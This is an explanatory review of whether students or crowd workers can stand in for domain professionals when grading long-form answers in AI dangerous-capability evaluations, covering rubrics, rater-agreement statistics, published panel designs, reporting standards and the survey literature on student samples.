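# Can Students or Crowd Workers Replace Domain Professionals in Grading Dangerous-Capability Evaluations?

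## What graders do in a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with chemical or biological weapons or a cyberattack. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the companies that build them run the tests around the time of a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the tests, describes them as a key component of the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies publish the results in "model reports" and cite them to support claims about how risky a model is.

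Some of these tests end in a long written answer that a person has to grade. Domain professionals, meaning people with advanced training and working experience in the answer's field, are the obvious graders, but they are scarce and expensive. Evaluators are therefore often tempted to use a substitute grader, such as a student, a general research assistant, or a crowd worker who takes short paid tasks online. Using a substitute is worthwhile only if it leads to the same conclusion about the model as a professional's grade would, which depends partly on what the evaluator wants the grade for.

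### Which answers need a grader

Many tests need no grader when they are run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical one, a public set of chemistry questions called WMDP-Chem. A program shows the model a question with four options labelled A to D, checks which letter the model rates most likely, and compares that letter with a stored key. Domain experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them, so the test needed professional judgement only when it was being made. In cybersecurity, evaluators use capture-the-flag exercises, hiding a secret string (the flag) inside a target system. A model that returns the string has evidently got in, so nobody needs to judge how it did so.

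These scores are easy to produce, but they measure something narrow. *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that higher accuracy on the chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. McCaslin and colleagues add that the options in a multiple-choice test can lead a model to the right answer, and that the scores may correlate poorly with performance on open-ended questions.

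A person planning harm would ask a model for a procedure, so evaluators also want to test how well models write procedures. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes one way to do this for the UK's AI Security Institute. The model has to write step-by-step instructions for a laboratory goal. A good answer runs to more than 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against roughly 300 for an ordinary question, and a human expert would need several hours to write a perfect one. Competent scientists would also choose different routes to the same goal, so someone has to judge each answer rather than match it against a key. The institute uses an autograder, a language model that scores answers against a rubric, for most of this grading, but human experts still check a sample.

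### From question to reported score

Explaining how to make one litre of 50 millimolar Tris buffer at pH 7.5 is a harmless task with the same structure as the tasks in these evaluations. A buffer is a solution that holds its acidity steady, and this one is common in biology laboratories. The rubric, a written guide to what earns points, might give three points for the right mass of Tris, two for dissolving it in less than the full litre of water, three for setting the pH with hydrochloric acid at the temperature of use, and two for topping up to a litre only afterwards.

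Suppose a model answers: "Weigh out 6.06 grams of Tris, dissolve in 800 millilitres of water, adjust the pH to 7.5, and top up to one litre." A grader can easily award seven of the ten points. The other three depend on the pH step, because the answer names no acid and no temperature. The pH of Tris changes noticeably with temperature, and a chemist who has lost a week of work to this will probably withhold the points and give a 7. A student who sees that the answer includes a pH step may well give a 10.

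Pencharz and colleagues had a similar problem with a task on genetically engineering petunias. Their rubric required an answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, but the autograder tended to accept a generic one. When human experts regraded a small sample of answers that the autograder had marked as feasible, they downgraded more than 70% of them, often because the vector wasn't named. The experts had followed the rubric closely rather than using their own discretion. The team left open whether naming the vector affects the chance of success, so it isn't obvious that the stricter grade was the better measure of capability.

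Evaluators rarely put a single grade straight into a model report. In McCaslin and colleagues' exemplary procedure, three graders score each answer independently, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. If they disagree, they discuss the answer for 15 minutes, and if they still disagree, the evaluators drop the question. The average or consensus of several professionals' grades then becomes the reference grade, which evaluators treat as correct.

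The evaluators next combine the grades across answers into a score and compare it with a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state, preferably before running the test, which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Pencharz and colleagues set their threshold at 5 out of 10. A plan graded below 5 lacks something essential and would fail, while a plan graded 5 or higher counts as feasible. The chemist's 7 and the student's 10 are therefore both above the threshold, whereas a 3 and a 6 would fall on opposite sides of it.

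### Three jobs a student might do

In this literature, students serve as participants, as a baseline and as graders, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one role for a finding about another.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who worked in a laboratory as participants and did no grading. Of the 77 who could use language models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

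A human baseline is a group of people who answer the same questions as the model, so that readers can interpret a score of, say, 60%. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' illustrations, science undergraduates score 60%, and a model that scores lower counts as lacking the capability. Professionals can also serve as a baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of novices, some of them undergraduates, with those of experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from language models.

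Graders score answers that someone else wrote. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 answers to specialised biology questions over about four hours. They used the same rubric as three doctoral-level biologists, whose averaged grades were the reference. The RAND team calls the assistants "nonexpert human baselines", which is confusing because they answered no biology questions. Their grading was a baseline for the autograder's grading.

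Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a study for Amazon in which different people wrote and graded the plans. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Participants in the chemistry arm needed to have completed at least one college-level chemistry course, but not a degree in the subject. They wrote plans, some with a model's help and some without. Panels of experts then graded the plans without knowing which group each came from.

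That design requires participants who lack expertise, because the concern is what a novice could do with help, but the same lack of expertise may make someone a worse grader. A result showing that students are the right participants is therefore not evidence that they can grade, and if anything it suggests they may be less suited to it.

A different body of research examines subject-pool validity, the extent to which results from a convenient sample such as students hold for the population of interest. Software engineering has many such studies, but they mostly concern how people perform a task, not how they judge someone else's answer. A grader who could not make the buffer unaided can still check whether "6.06 grams" appears in an answer, and a technician who makes it every week from a recipe may not know which omission would ruin it. Evidence about performance therefore applies to grading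 only if both depend on the same knowledge, which is most plausible where the rubric leaves the grader something to work out.

### Measuring the gap between two graders

The rater gap is the systematic difference between the grades that substitute graders and professionals give the same answers. If the gap has the same size and direction on every task, it is a constant offset, and an evaluator can subtract it. A task-specific gap, which changes with the task or the answer, is much harder to correct.

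The invented grades below show both. Models X and Y each wrote two answers, graded from 0 to 10, and the last row is for the buffer protocol. The lenient student adds three points to every grade. The swayed student grades Model X's answers three points too high because the prose is polished, and Model Y's three points too low because they are terse.

| Answer | Reference grade | Lenient student | Swayed student |
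|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, answer 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model Y, answer 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Model X, answer 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Model Y, answer 2 | 7 | 10 | 4 |

Researchers summarise tables like this with a handful of statistics, and the two students come out as follows.

| Measure | Lenient student | Swayed student |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised mean absolute error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.32 |
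| Cohen's kappa, with a pass mark of 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance from the reference grade, whether above or below it. Both students are off by three points every time, so their mean absolute error is 3. Dividing this by the length of the scale gives a normalised error of 0.30, which can be compared across tests with different scales. A substitute grader cannot realistically be expected to reach zero, because even experts disagree. In *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmless laboratory decisions, two experts differed from each other by an average of 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 3, or 0.11 after normalising.

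Correlation measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together in a straight line. The lenient student correlates perfectly with the professionals while being wrong by three points on every answer. Real graders do this as well. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven autograders with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation of the seven, 0.74, and yet its marks averaged 41 points lower than the assistants'. By mean absolute error it came sixth. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, 0.46, with an average error of only 14 points. (The autograders worked from a slightly modified rubric and without a report of what happened when the code ran, which may explain some of the harshness.)

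Cohen's kappa applies to categories such as pass and fail, and corrects for chance agreement. With a pass mark of 5, the professionals pass two of the four answers and the lenient student passes three. They agree on three answers, so observed agreement is 0.75. Two graders passing answers at random at those rates would agree half the time (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The swayed student also gets 0.5. Kappa does not distinguish between the lenient student's one wrong verdict, which is a false alarm in a dangerous-capability test, and the swayed student's, which is a missed warning.

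Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that Cohen's kappa works only when the same two graders score every item, and that on an ordered scale the unweighted version treats small and large disagreements alike. Weighted versions fix the second problem. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades, so it suits crowds. It is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). For numerical grades, disagreement means the squared difference. Observed disagreement is 9 for both students, since every pair of grades is three apart. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the eight pooled grades, about 16.6 for the lenient student and 14.9 for the swayed one, so the alphas are 0.46 and 0.39. *Some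 common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists as a drawback that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random error. The two students' similar alphas illustrate this.

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain two versions. The absolute-agreement version divides the variance between answers by the sum of that variance, the variance due to the graders' biases, and the variance due to noise. For the lenient student that is 6.67 / (6.67 + 4.5 + 0), or 0.60. The consistency version leaves the bias out of the denominator, which raises the figure to 1. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both, because a consistency value well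 above the agreement value suggests a bias. Comparing the two does not reveal the swayed student's bias, which is toward one model and against the other. The two errors cancel in the average, and the ICC formula counts what remains as noise, so the student's two values are close together (the consistency value is the lower one only because the sample is so small).

Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model is deployed, and 0.67 for exploratory work. Both students fall well short. Subtracting three points would make the lenient student's scores correct, provided the evaluator knows the offset and it holds on the next task. Subtracting a fixed number would not help with the swayed student's scores. An evaluator who saw only alpha would judge the two students almost equally unreliable.

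### What it means to stand in for a professional

The claim that students can replace professionals might mean that they give individual answers the same grades, rank models in the same order, or produce grades that lead to the same safety decision. Neither student meets the first standard, which is the most demanding because a grader who matched the professionals on every answer would also match their model rankings and safety decisions.

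The reference grades average 3 for Model X and 5 for Model Y. The lenient student's grades average 6 and 8, which ranks the models correctly and preserves the two-point difference between them. The swayed student's grades average 6 and 2, which wrongly ranks Model X as more capable, even though that student's average rater gap is zero.

The decision depends on where the threshold lies. If an average of 5 triggers extra safeguards, the professionals would apply them to Y only, the lenient student to both models, and the swayed student to X only. If the threshold is 9, all three would agree that neither model needs them. Poor grading can be harmless when the true score is far from the threshold. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper, draws the same distinction: researchers need consistent raters to pick out the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but they need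 absolute agreement to select every face above a preset score.

It also matters whether the decision rests on a level (an absolute score) or an effect (the difference between two conditions). A rule like McCaslin and colleagues' 60% line uses a level, so the lenient student's three extra points could put a model above it. Gupta and colleagues measure uplift as an effect, comparing the average grades of plans written with and without a model's help. If X and Y were those two groups, the lenient student would report the same two-point difference as the professionals, because the extra points cancel out. They cancel only if the scale leaves room to add them to both groups' grades. A plan that deserves a 9 cannot get a 12, so a lenient grader reports less uplift than there was when the assisted plans are very good.

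## Who grades technical answers now

Evaluators who publish their methods mostly recruit people with doctorates or long careers in the field to grade biology and chemistry answers. They use anywhere from one to 67 graders and differ widely in whom they count as an expert. At least one large panel was open to people who had not yet finished a PhD.

### From one grader to 67

In OpenAI's uplift study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students each attempted five written tasks about creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with biosecurity specialists, wrote the tasks and a rubric for each. One of its experts, who had a PhD in virology and more than ten years' experience assessing threats from scientific research, scored the roughly 500 answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and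 innovation. A second external expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI also checked them with an autograder. The experts could not see whether a participant had used GPT-4 or only the internet.

The wording suggests that the second expert reviewed existing scores rather than grading the answers independently. That is a weaker check, because a reviewer can easily accept a score that someone else has already given. Because the study measured GPT-4's effect on scores, uneven grading errors would have mattered more than uniform strictness. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by only 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Under the accuracy rubric, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps in the same category, so one misjudgement by the grader could lower an answer's score by several points. OpenAI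 also noticed that people with the model wrote longer answers. A grader impressed by length would overstate the model's effect, and the length might also hint at who had used the model.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) piloted a set of open-ended questions about bacterial threats. Fifteen experts graded 942 answers from a single model. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 answers on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and safety, making about 1,000 to 2,000 judgements in total. Those figures imply roughly three to six graders per answer.

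The experts worked online, on their own schedules. Three tried a prototype grading tool, ran into technical problems (one bug skipped questions) and switched to the tool that the other 12 were using. Users of that tool also complained that it was hard to navigate the dataset and read the longer answers. Some of the error in professional grades presumably comes from working conditions like these, which would affect students just as much.

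The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues is the largest of these efforts. It had 46 technical roles, with 12 each for chemistry and biology and 11 each for radiological and nuclear plans. Another 32 operational experts, with knowledge of terrorism, organised crime or policing, worked across all four domains. The radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, which probably explains why the 78 roles were filled by only 67 people. Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, and one or two more joined if they disagreed. Based on the sizes of the study's groups, there were about 700 plans, so the panel produced at least 2,800 gradings, or about 40 per person. For an earlier Amazon model, Nova Premier, Gupta and colleagues list only three experts and 120 prompts.

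One expert graded the biology uplift trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection, which makes Beam, recruited 20 people with no scientific education and gave them five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. The expert marked each plan pass or fail on 14 weighted indicators. Those marks made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the stages in order.

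Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one participant with Kimi K3 scored 56. If the expert had given that plan a zero, the Kimi K3 average would have been 1.0, and most of the difference between the models would have disappeared. Reflection recognises the outlier and concludes only that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion would be in doubt if any of the zeros should have been higher. As far as the published method shows, nobody regraded them, though a second expert would have had only 20 plans to read.

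Reflection relied much less on people in its other tests. A jury of three language models graded its free-text biology questions, and its chemistry and cyber tests needed no grader.

These studies are less independent than they look. Ackerman's consultancy, Nemesys Insights, ran the bacterial pilot with a partner, worked with Amazon on its study, and helped Reflection write the Beam rubric. If the firm overlooks something about what makes a plan workable, all three studies could share the error.

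### What counts as an expert

Technical experts on Amazon's panel needed either a PhD in the relevant domain, completed or at an advanced stage, or specific expertise in the weapons concerned. For the radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor also qualified. Operational experts qualified through advanced PhD study of terrorist or criminal tactics, peer-reviewed research, or military, intelligence or police work, typically for ten years or more. Gupta and colleagues found the experts through a network similar to the one that supplied their novices, which included professors, university mailing lists and social media.

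An "expert" panel can therefore already include students. A final-year chemistry PhD student has probably spent years in the lab, unlike the undergraduates most evaluators would have in mind as a cheap substitute. Still, including PhD students makes it harder to distinguish substitute graders from the professionals whose grades are supposed to be the reference.

Having PhD students on the panel also made one of its tasks rather awkward. The experts rated the quality of the model's instruction on a four-point scale, on which "near expert" meant the level of a PhD student or teaching assistant. Any PhD student on the panel therefore had to judge whether the model was teaching at a level above their own. The panel judged the instruction to be expert-level or better for 19% of the model-assisted plans in biology and 69% in chemistry. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many students there were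 or how they graded, but the individual grades presumably exist and could be used to check whether students graded hazardous material more generously than PhDs did.

The field of expertise may matter more than the degree. Amazon's technical and operational experts separately estimated the chance that each plan would cause mass casualties. For the model-assisted biological plans, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%. For the radiological plans, both groups averaged 21%. Everyone involved was a qualified grader by the study's rules, and yet the gap between the two groups was 17 points in one domain and nothing in another. Nobody carried out the plans, so there is no way to say which group was right. One plausible explanation is that the operational experts could not see why the biology would fail, in which case a student might well make the same mistake.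 (Amazon's rule for this criterion used the lower of the two averages.)

The bacterial pilot's single panel of 15 experts included PhD-level microbiologists, specialists in biodefence and people who knew about covert operations. The grading tool put answers into random batches, so unless Ackerman and colleagues restricted the batches by topic, some of the microbiology answers went to experts in other fields, who were closer to intelligent outsiders than to domain professionals when grading them.

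### What happens when graders disagree

Suppose two chemists give the buffer protocol a 7, while a third, who expects the missing temperature to ruin the experiment, gives it a 3. The final grade depends on the evaluator's procedure for handling disagreement.

Ackerman and colleagues took the median and discarded any score that differed from it by more than a quarter of the scale. The median here is 7, and the 3 is four points away on a ten-point range, so the 3 is discarded and the answer's score stays at 7.

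Amazon started with two technical experts. It added another if their scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or if their likelihood estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points, and then averaged all the scores. For example, if the first two chemists gave a 7 and a 3 and the third gave a 7, the result would be 5.7.

In the exemplary procedure of McCaslin and colleagues, the three chemists would discuss their disagreement. If the dissenter persuaded the other two, the grade would become 3, below a pass mark of 5.

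Discarding a lone dissenter's score assumes the grader was careless, when that grader may be the only one in the group who has done the experiment. In the bacterial pilot, discarding such scores moved the reported medians by less than 2%, and Ackerman and colleagues mention a slower alternative in which experts revise their scores until they converge. But the rule would be risky on a panel of two students and one professional. If both students missed a flaw that the professional caught, the rule would discard the only correct grade.

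A related weakness of Amazon's rule is that it can only detect disagreement. A student who adds three points to every grade would trigger it each time when paired with an accurate professional, but never when paired with a student who is lenient in the same way, and the two students' agreement statistics would look excellent. Evaluators could address this by pairing each student with a professional for at least a sample of answers, though they would give up part of the saving.

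Gupta and colleagues do not report how often they needed the additional expert. A rate of 5% of plans would mean that two graders are usually enough, while a rate of 50% would mean that even qualified people were reading the same plan very differently.

### What the developers' model reports leave out

Anthropic's 2026 system card (model report) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a lot of detail about the people who tested the model in biology and chemistry, but much less about the people who graded what those testers produced.

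In Anthropic's expert red teaming, the specialists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help also rated how much it had helped, from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. Each expert rated a scenario from their own session, so the third may have had a stricter standard, a harder scenario or less skill at questioning the model. Having several experts grade the same transcripts would have distinguished between these explanations.

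On this scale, a 3 means guidance comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. A student might recognise a 0 or a 1 but probably could not tell a 3 from a 4. This problem grows as models improve. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether the model can replace or speed up expert researchers, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out. Someone who could competently grade help for a novice may lack the expertise to judge that.

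Anthropic also reports on a harmless planning exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. The same "independent domain experts" graded every team's plan. In the card's account of the exercise, Anthropic does not report how many graders there were, how it or its partner found them, or how closely they agreed.

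Those omissions affect how to read the result. Teams with plant pathologists scored only marginally higher than teams of general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell their submissions apart. Anthropic interprets this as the generalists largely overcoming their lack of expertise with the model's help. But the graders' scores may have been too noisy to show the difference. The specialists had noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged, and a hurried grader can miss that kind of detail. An agreement statistic would have helped to decide between the two explanations, although it would have been imprecise with so few teams.

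The same card has some indirect evidence about substitute graders. Reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. Challenging an answer and checking one require much the same knowledge, so a grader who could not catch the errors as a user would probably miss them when grading.

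Anthropic has begun to use more junior people as testers. Its in-house STEM Fellows joined the red teaming for the first time and tried to design a harmful agent. Their plans were rated marginally feasible, but the card does not identify who rated them. In an earlier trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic contracted participants from two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and had the consultancy Deloitte grade their plans with a detailed rubric. Readers can infer little about the graders' qualifications from the consultancy's name. The institute listed no such trial for the six other companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

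OpenAI has also used experts as a human baseline rather than as graders. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), 12 experts with PhDs answered 52 questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and the 80th percentile of their scores became the threshold for the models.

OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Human graders matter less in this domain when a machine can check the result.

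### What the STREAM standard asks about graders

STREAM, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, and three of them concern human graders. A model report earns half credit on each criterion for meeting a minimum and full credit for giving more detail.

- **The graders.** The minimum is to state their qualifications and any institutional affiliation. Full credit also requires their number and how the evaluator recruited them, and any training where there was some.
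- **The process.** The minimum is to describe the instructions and rubric and to state whether grading was blind. Full credit also requires the number of independent graders per answer and the method for settling disagreements.
- **The agreement.** The minimum is to state whether agreement was high. Full credit requires a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha. Where there are too few questions for one, the evaluator can say so and describe the disagreements in words.

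For the first criterion, McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a good disclosure, in which five graders have microbiology PhDs, two hours of training and no conflicts of interest. If an autograder did the grading, they want the report to state whether anyone validated it against human experts and, if so, how many and with what qualifications.

The STREAM standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A company that used one undergraduate as its only grader could get full credit on the first criterion by describing the undergraduate properly. This is reasonable for a reporting standard, since readers can then discount the result themselves, but it means a high STREAM score is not evidence of good graders.

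STREAM's first version covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It does not cover uplift studies or red teaming, although McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the same requirements to matter there. Its questions about graders fit the studies above well enough for a comparison.

| Study | Graders | Gradings per answer | Blind to use of the model? | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
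| OpenAI, 2024 | 2 experts | 1, then confirmed | Yes | Not described |
| Ackerman and colleagues | 15 experts | About 3 to 6 | Does not apply, as a model wrote every answer | Outlying scores discarded |
| Gupta and colleagues | 67 experts, possibly including PhD students | 4 to 6 | Yes | Additional expert, then an average |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, uplift trial | 1 expert | 1 | Not stated | Does not arise |
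| Anthropic, crop exercise | Number not given | Not given | Not stated | Not given |

None of the five comes with an agreement statistic. This is the most important gap for anyone thinking of using students, because a student's disagreement with a professional means little without knowing how much professionals disagree with each other. The Amazon study would do well on the first two criteria and poorly on the third.

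In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because the documentation was among the most detailed available. According to Gupta and colleagues, research using the standard has found no report that satisfies its criteria.

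Some of these omissions may be deliberate, because describing the grading can reveal what a successful answer contains. McCaslin and colleagues let companies leave out hazardous details without penalty if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from it in the report. They also let companies withhold anything likely to identify a grader. Neither exception seems to justify leaving out the number of graders or how well they agreed.

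### Why crowds are hard to use

Crowd work divides a task among many people, but evaluators of biological and chemical risks want as few people as possible to see the material. OpenAI considered this when choosing its sample size, reasoning that each run of the study would expose a new group of people to information about biological threats, and that other companies would expose more people.

The two aims conflict badly, as a rough calculation shows. OpenAI's two experts graded about 500 answers. If a crowd had graded them instead, with five workers per answer and 25 answers per worker, the study would have needed 100 workers, as many as it had participants.

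A grader also sees more than a participant. Each of OpenAI's participants saw the questions and whatever they could find in a few hours. The graders had the rubric, which was based on ideal answers, and about 100 attempts at each task, including those that experts had written with a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's precautions for participants are therefore a sensible minimum for graders. It admitted only US citizens and permanent residents, ran criminal background checks, trained participants in confidentiality and the risks of dual-use research (work that can serve both good and harmful ends), and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The experts worked at a secure site, under observation and without their phones. An online crowd worker is usually anonymous to the evaluator and works at home, where nothing prevents them from photographing the screen.

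Evaluators can try to make the material safer, but this tends to make grading harder. Nemesys Insights and its experts left several key indicators out of the Beam rubric so that the rubric would not be hazardous. A professional may notice when a plan lacks a step that the rubric omits, but cannot deduct points for it if they follow the rubric strictly. A student would probably not notice. In the bacterial pilot, Ackerman and colleagues supplied no model answers, which lowered the risk from a leak but left the graders to rely on their own knowledge. Redacting the answers also makes grading harder. If an evaluator blacked out the acid and the temperature in a buffer protocol, nobody could grade the pH step.

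Replacing dangerous organisms with harmless ones would let more people take part. Ackerman and colleagues object that a model may have learned different things about the two. There is less public information about laboratory work with a controlled pathogen than with a common bacterium, but there can be much more about the pathogen's history as a weapon. Even if a crowd graded the harmless version accurately, its grades could be a poor measure of the model's knowledge of the dangerous one.

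Security costs also reduce the saving from hiring cheaper graders. OpenAI found that studies like its own need a considerable budget for participant pay, software development and security, and that it could not avoid most of these costs. It published no pay rates, so the following figures are invented. If vetting and training cost $1,000 per grader and each grader works for ten hours, a professional at $150 an hour costs $2,500 in total and a student at $30 an hour costs $1,300. The student therefore costs about half as much as the professional, despite earning a fifth of the wage. If the evaluator needs two students to get grades as reliable as one professional's, the students cost $2,600, slightly more than the professional.

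Vetted students and in-house staff are much more practical graders than an open crowd. OpenAI put 50 students through its background checks, and Anthropic's fellows already work for the company. A crowd could still grade harmless material such as the buffer protocol, but the evaluator would then have to show that a gap between raters measured on buffers also holds for the tasks the crowd is not allowed to see.

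## When students reproduce the results of professionals

Social scientists have argued for decades about whether students can stand in for other people in experiments. Most of their evidence concerns students doing tasks, not grading them, so it cannot settle whether students can grade a dangerous-capability evaluation. But it does show fairly precisely when replacing one group of people with another changes a result, and much of that reasoning applies to graders.

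### The case for student samples

The political scientists Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, defend student samples with a simple model. Suppose an experimenter shows a persuasive message to half of the participants and then asks everyone for their opinion. The effect of the message is the difference between the two halves. It may depend on some trait of the participants, Z, so that

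effect = b + cZ

Here b is the effect on someone whose Z is zero, and c is how much the effect changes when Z rises by one. The average effect in a sample is b + c × (average Z), so the average effects in two samples differ by c × (the difference in their average Z). A student sample therefore gives a misleading estimate only if c is not zero and the students' average Z differs from the target population's.

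In the worked example, Z is how firmly people already hold their opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated student sample has 90% of its members at 0 and 10% at 1, while the sample of political activists has the reverse.

| Simulated sample | Average Z | Effect if b = 4 and c = 0 | Effect if b = 5 and c = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| General public | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Political activists | 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 |

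It doesn't matter whom the experimenter recruits if everyone responds alike. But if firm opinions weaken the message's effect, an experimenter who used the students' 4.5 to estimate the effect on the public would overestimate it by 2 points, which is −5 × (0.1 − 0.5).

Druckman and Kam add that a researcher who suspects that Z matters can measure it and estimate b and c separately. They simulated 1,000 experiments with 200 participants each, and the student sample gave the right values on average, even though only 20 of its members had a Z of 1. The sample needs some variation in Z, and if there is very little, the estimates become too imprecise to use.

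These arguments support using student samples to estimate effects. The level of an opinion may also depend on Z, but that dependence cancels when the experimenter subtracts the results for one half of the sample from those for the other. It doesn't cancel when the researcher wants to estimate the level itself, and Druckman and Kam accept that their student sample would be the wrong one for estimating how firmly the public holds its opinions. Basil's *Student Samples in Research* illustrates the problem with a 1936 poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, which sampled people who owned a telephone or a car and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election.

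The model also applies to grading, with the grader as the participant, the answer as the message, and the grade as the response. Let Z be 0 for a student and 1 for a professional, and suppose that both grade the same plans, some written with an AI model's help and some without. If b is 2 and c is 0, both groups report an uplift of 2 points. This is true even if the students grade every plan 3 points too high, because the extra points cancel, as the lenient student's did.

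Suppose instead that the model makes plans more polished but not much more workable, and that only students reward polish. If b is still 2 and c is −1.5, students again report 2 points of uplift, but professionals report 0.5. Subtracting 3 from every student grade would correct the grades for unassisted plans but leave those for assisted plans 1.5 points too high.

A student sample is safe if c is zero or if students have the same Z as everyone else. Druckman and Kam rely partly on the second possibility. In a 2006 survey of Americans, they could not distinguish college students from the rest of the public, on average, in party loyalty, ideology, social trust or how closely they followed politics. Graders cannot meet the second condition because the relevant Z is professional knowledge, which by definition differs between students and professionals. Whether student graders are safe to use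 therefore depends on c, and researchers cannot estimate c from a panel made up only of students.

Druckman and Kam think the burden of proof should fall on whoever objects to a student sample. They apply this to an experiment by Mintz and colleagues, in which students and military officers made different decisions about counterterrorism. Mintz and colleagues concluded that student samples are often inappropriate. Druckman and Kam call that conclusion premature because nobody had identified which trait caused the difference, and a researcher who knew the trait could probably have modelled its effect with students alone. That reply is reasonable for someone testing a theory of decision-making. But an evaluator deciding whether to release a model needs the professionals' answer, and learning later why the students answered differently would not help much.

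### Evidence from psychology and economics

*On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (Peterson, 2001) pooled meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, to examine how often students and other people give different results. Four of the meta-analyses, with more than 650,000 subjects in total, measured how much people's responses resemble one another. Another 30, with more than 350,000 subjects, gave effect sizes for 65 behavioural or psychological relationships.

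Students' responses were slightly more alike than other people's. If that carries over to grading, students would agree with each other slightly more than professionals do without being more accurate, so their agreement statistics would overstate how well they grade. *The Use and Misuse of Student Samples* (Ashraf and Merunka, 2016) lists Peterson's work among the studies that found different effects for students and non-students.

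Individual comparisons disagree on whether relationships between variables hold across samples. Basil describes a 2002 study by Basil and colleagues that compared how college students, a web sample and people reached by random telephone calls reacted to the death of Princess Diana. The groups differed in age, gender and how strongly they identified with her. In all three, however, people who identified with her more were also keener to watch the funeral, and the strength of that relationship was statistically consistent. By contrast, Peterson and Merunka (2014) analysed studies of ethics across about four dozen samples and found that both the averages and the relationships between variables differed significantly from sample to sample.

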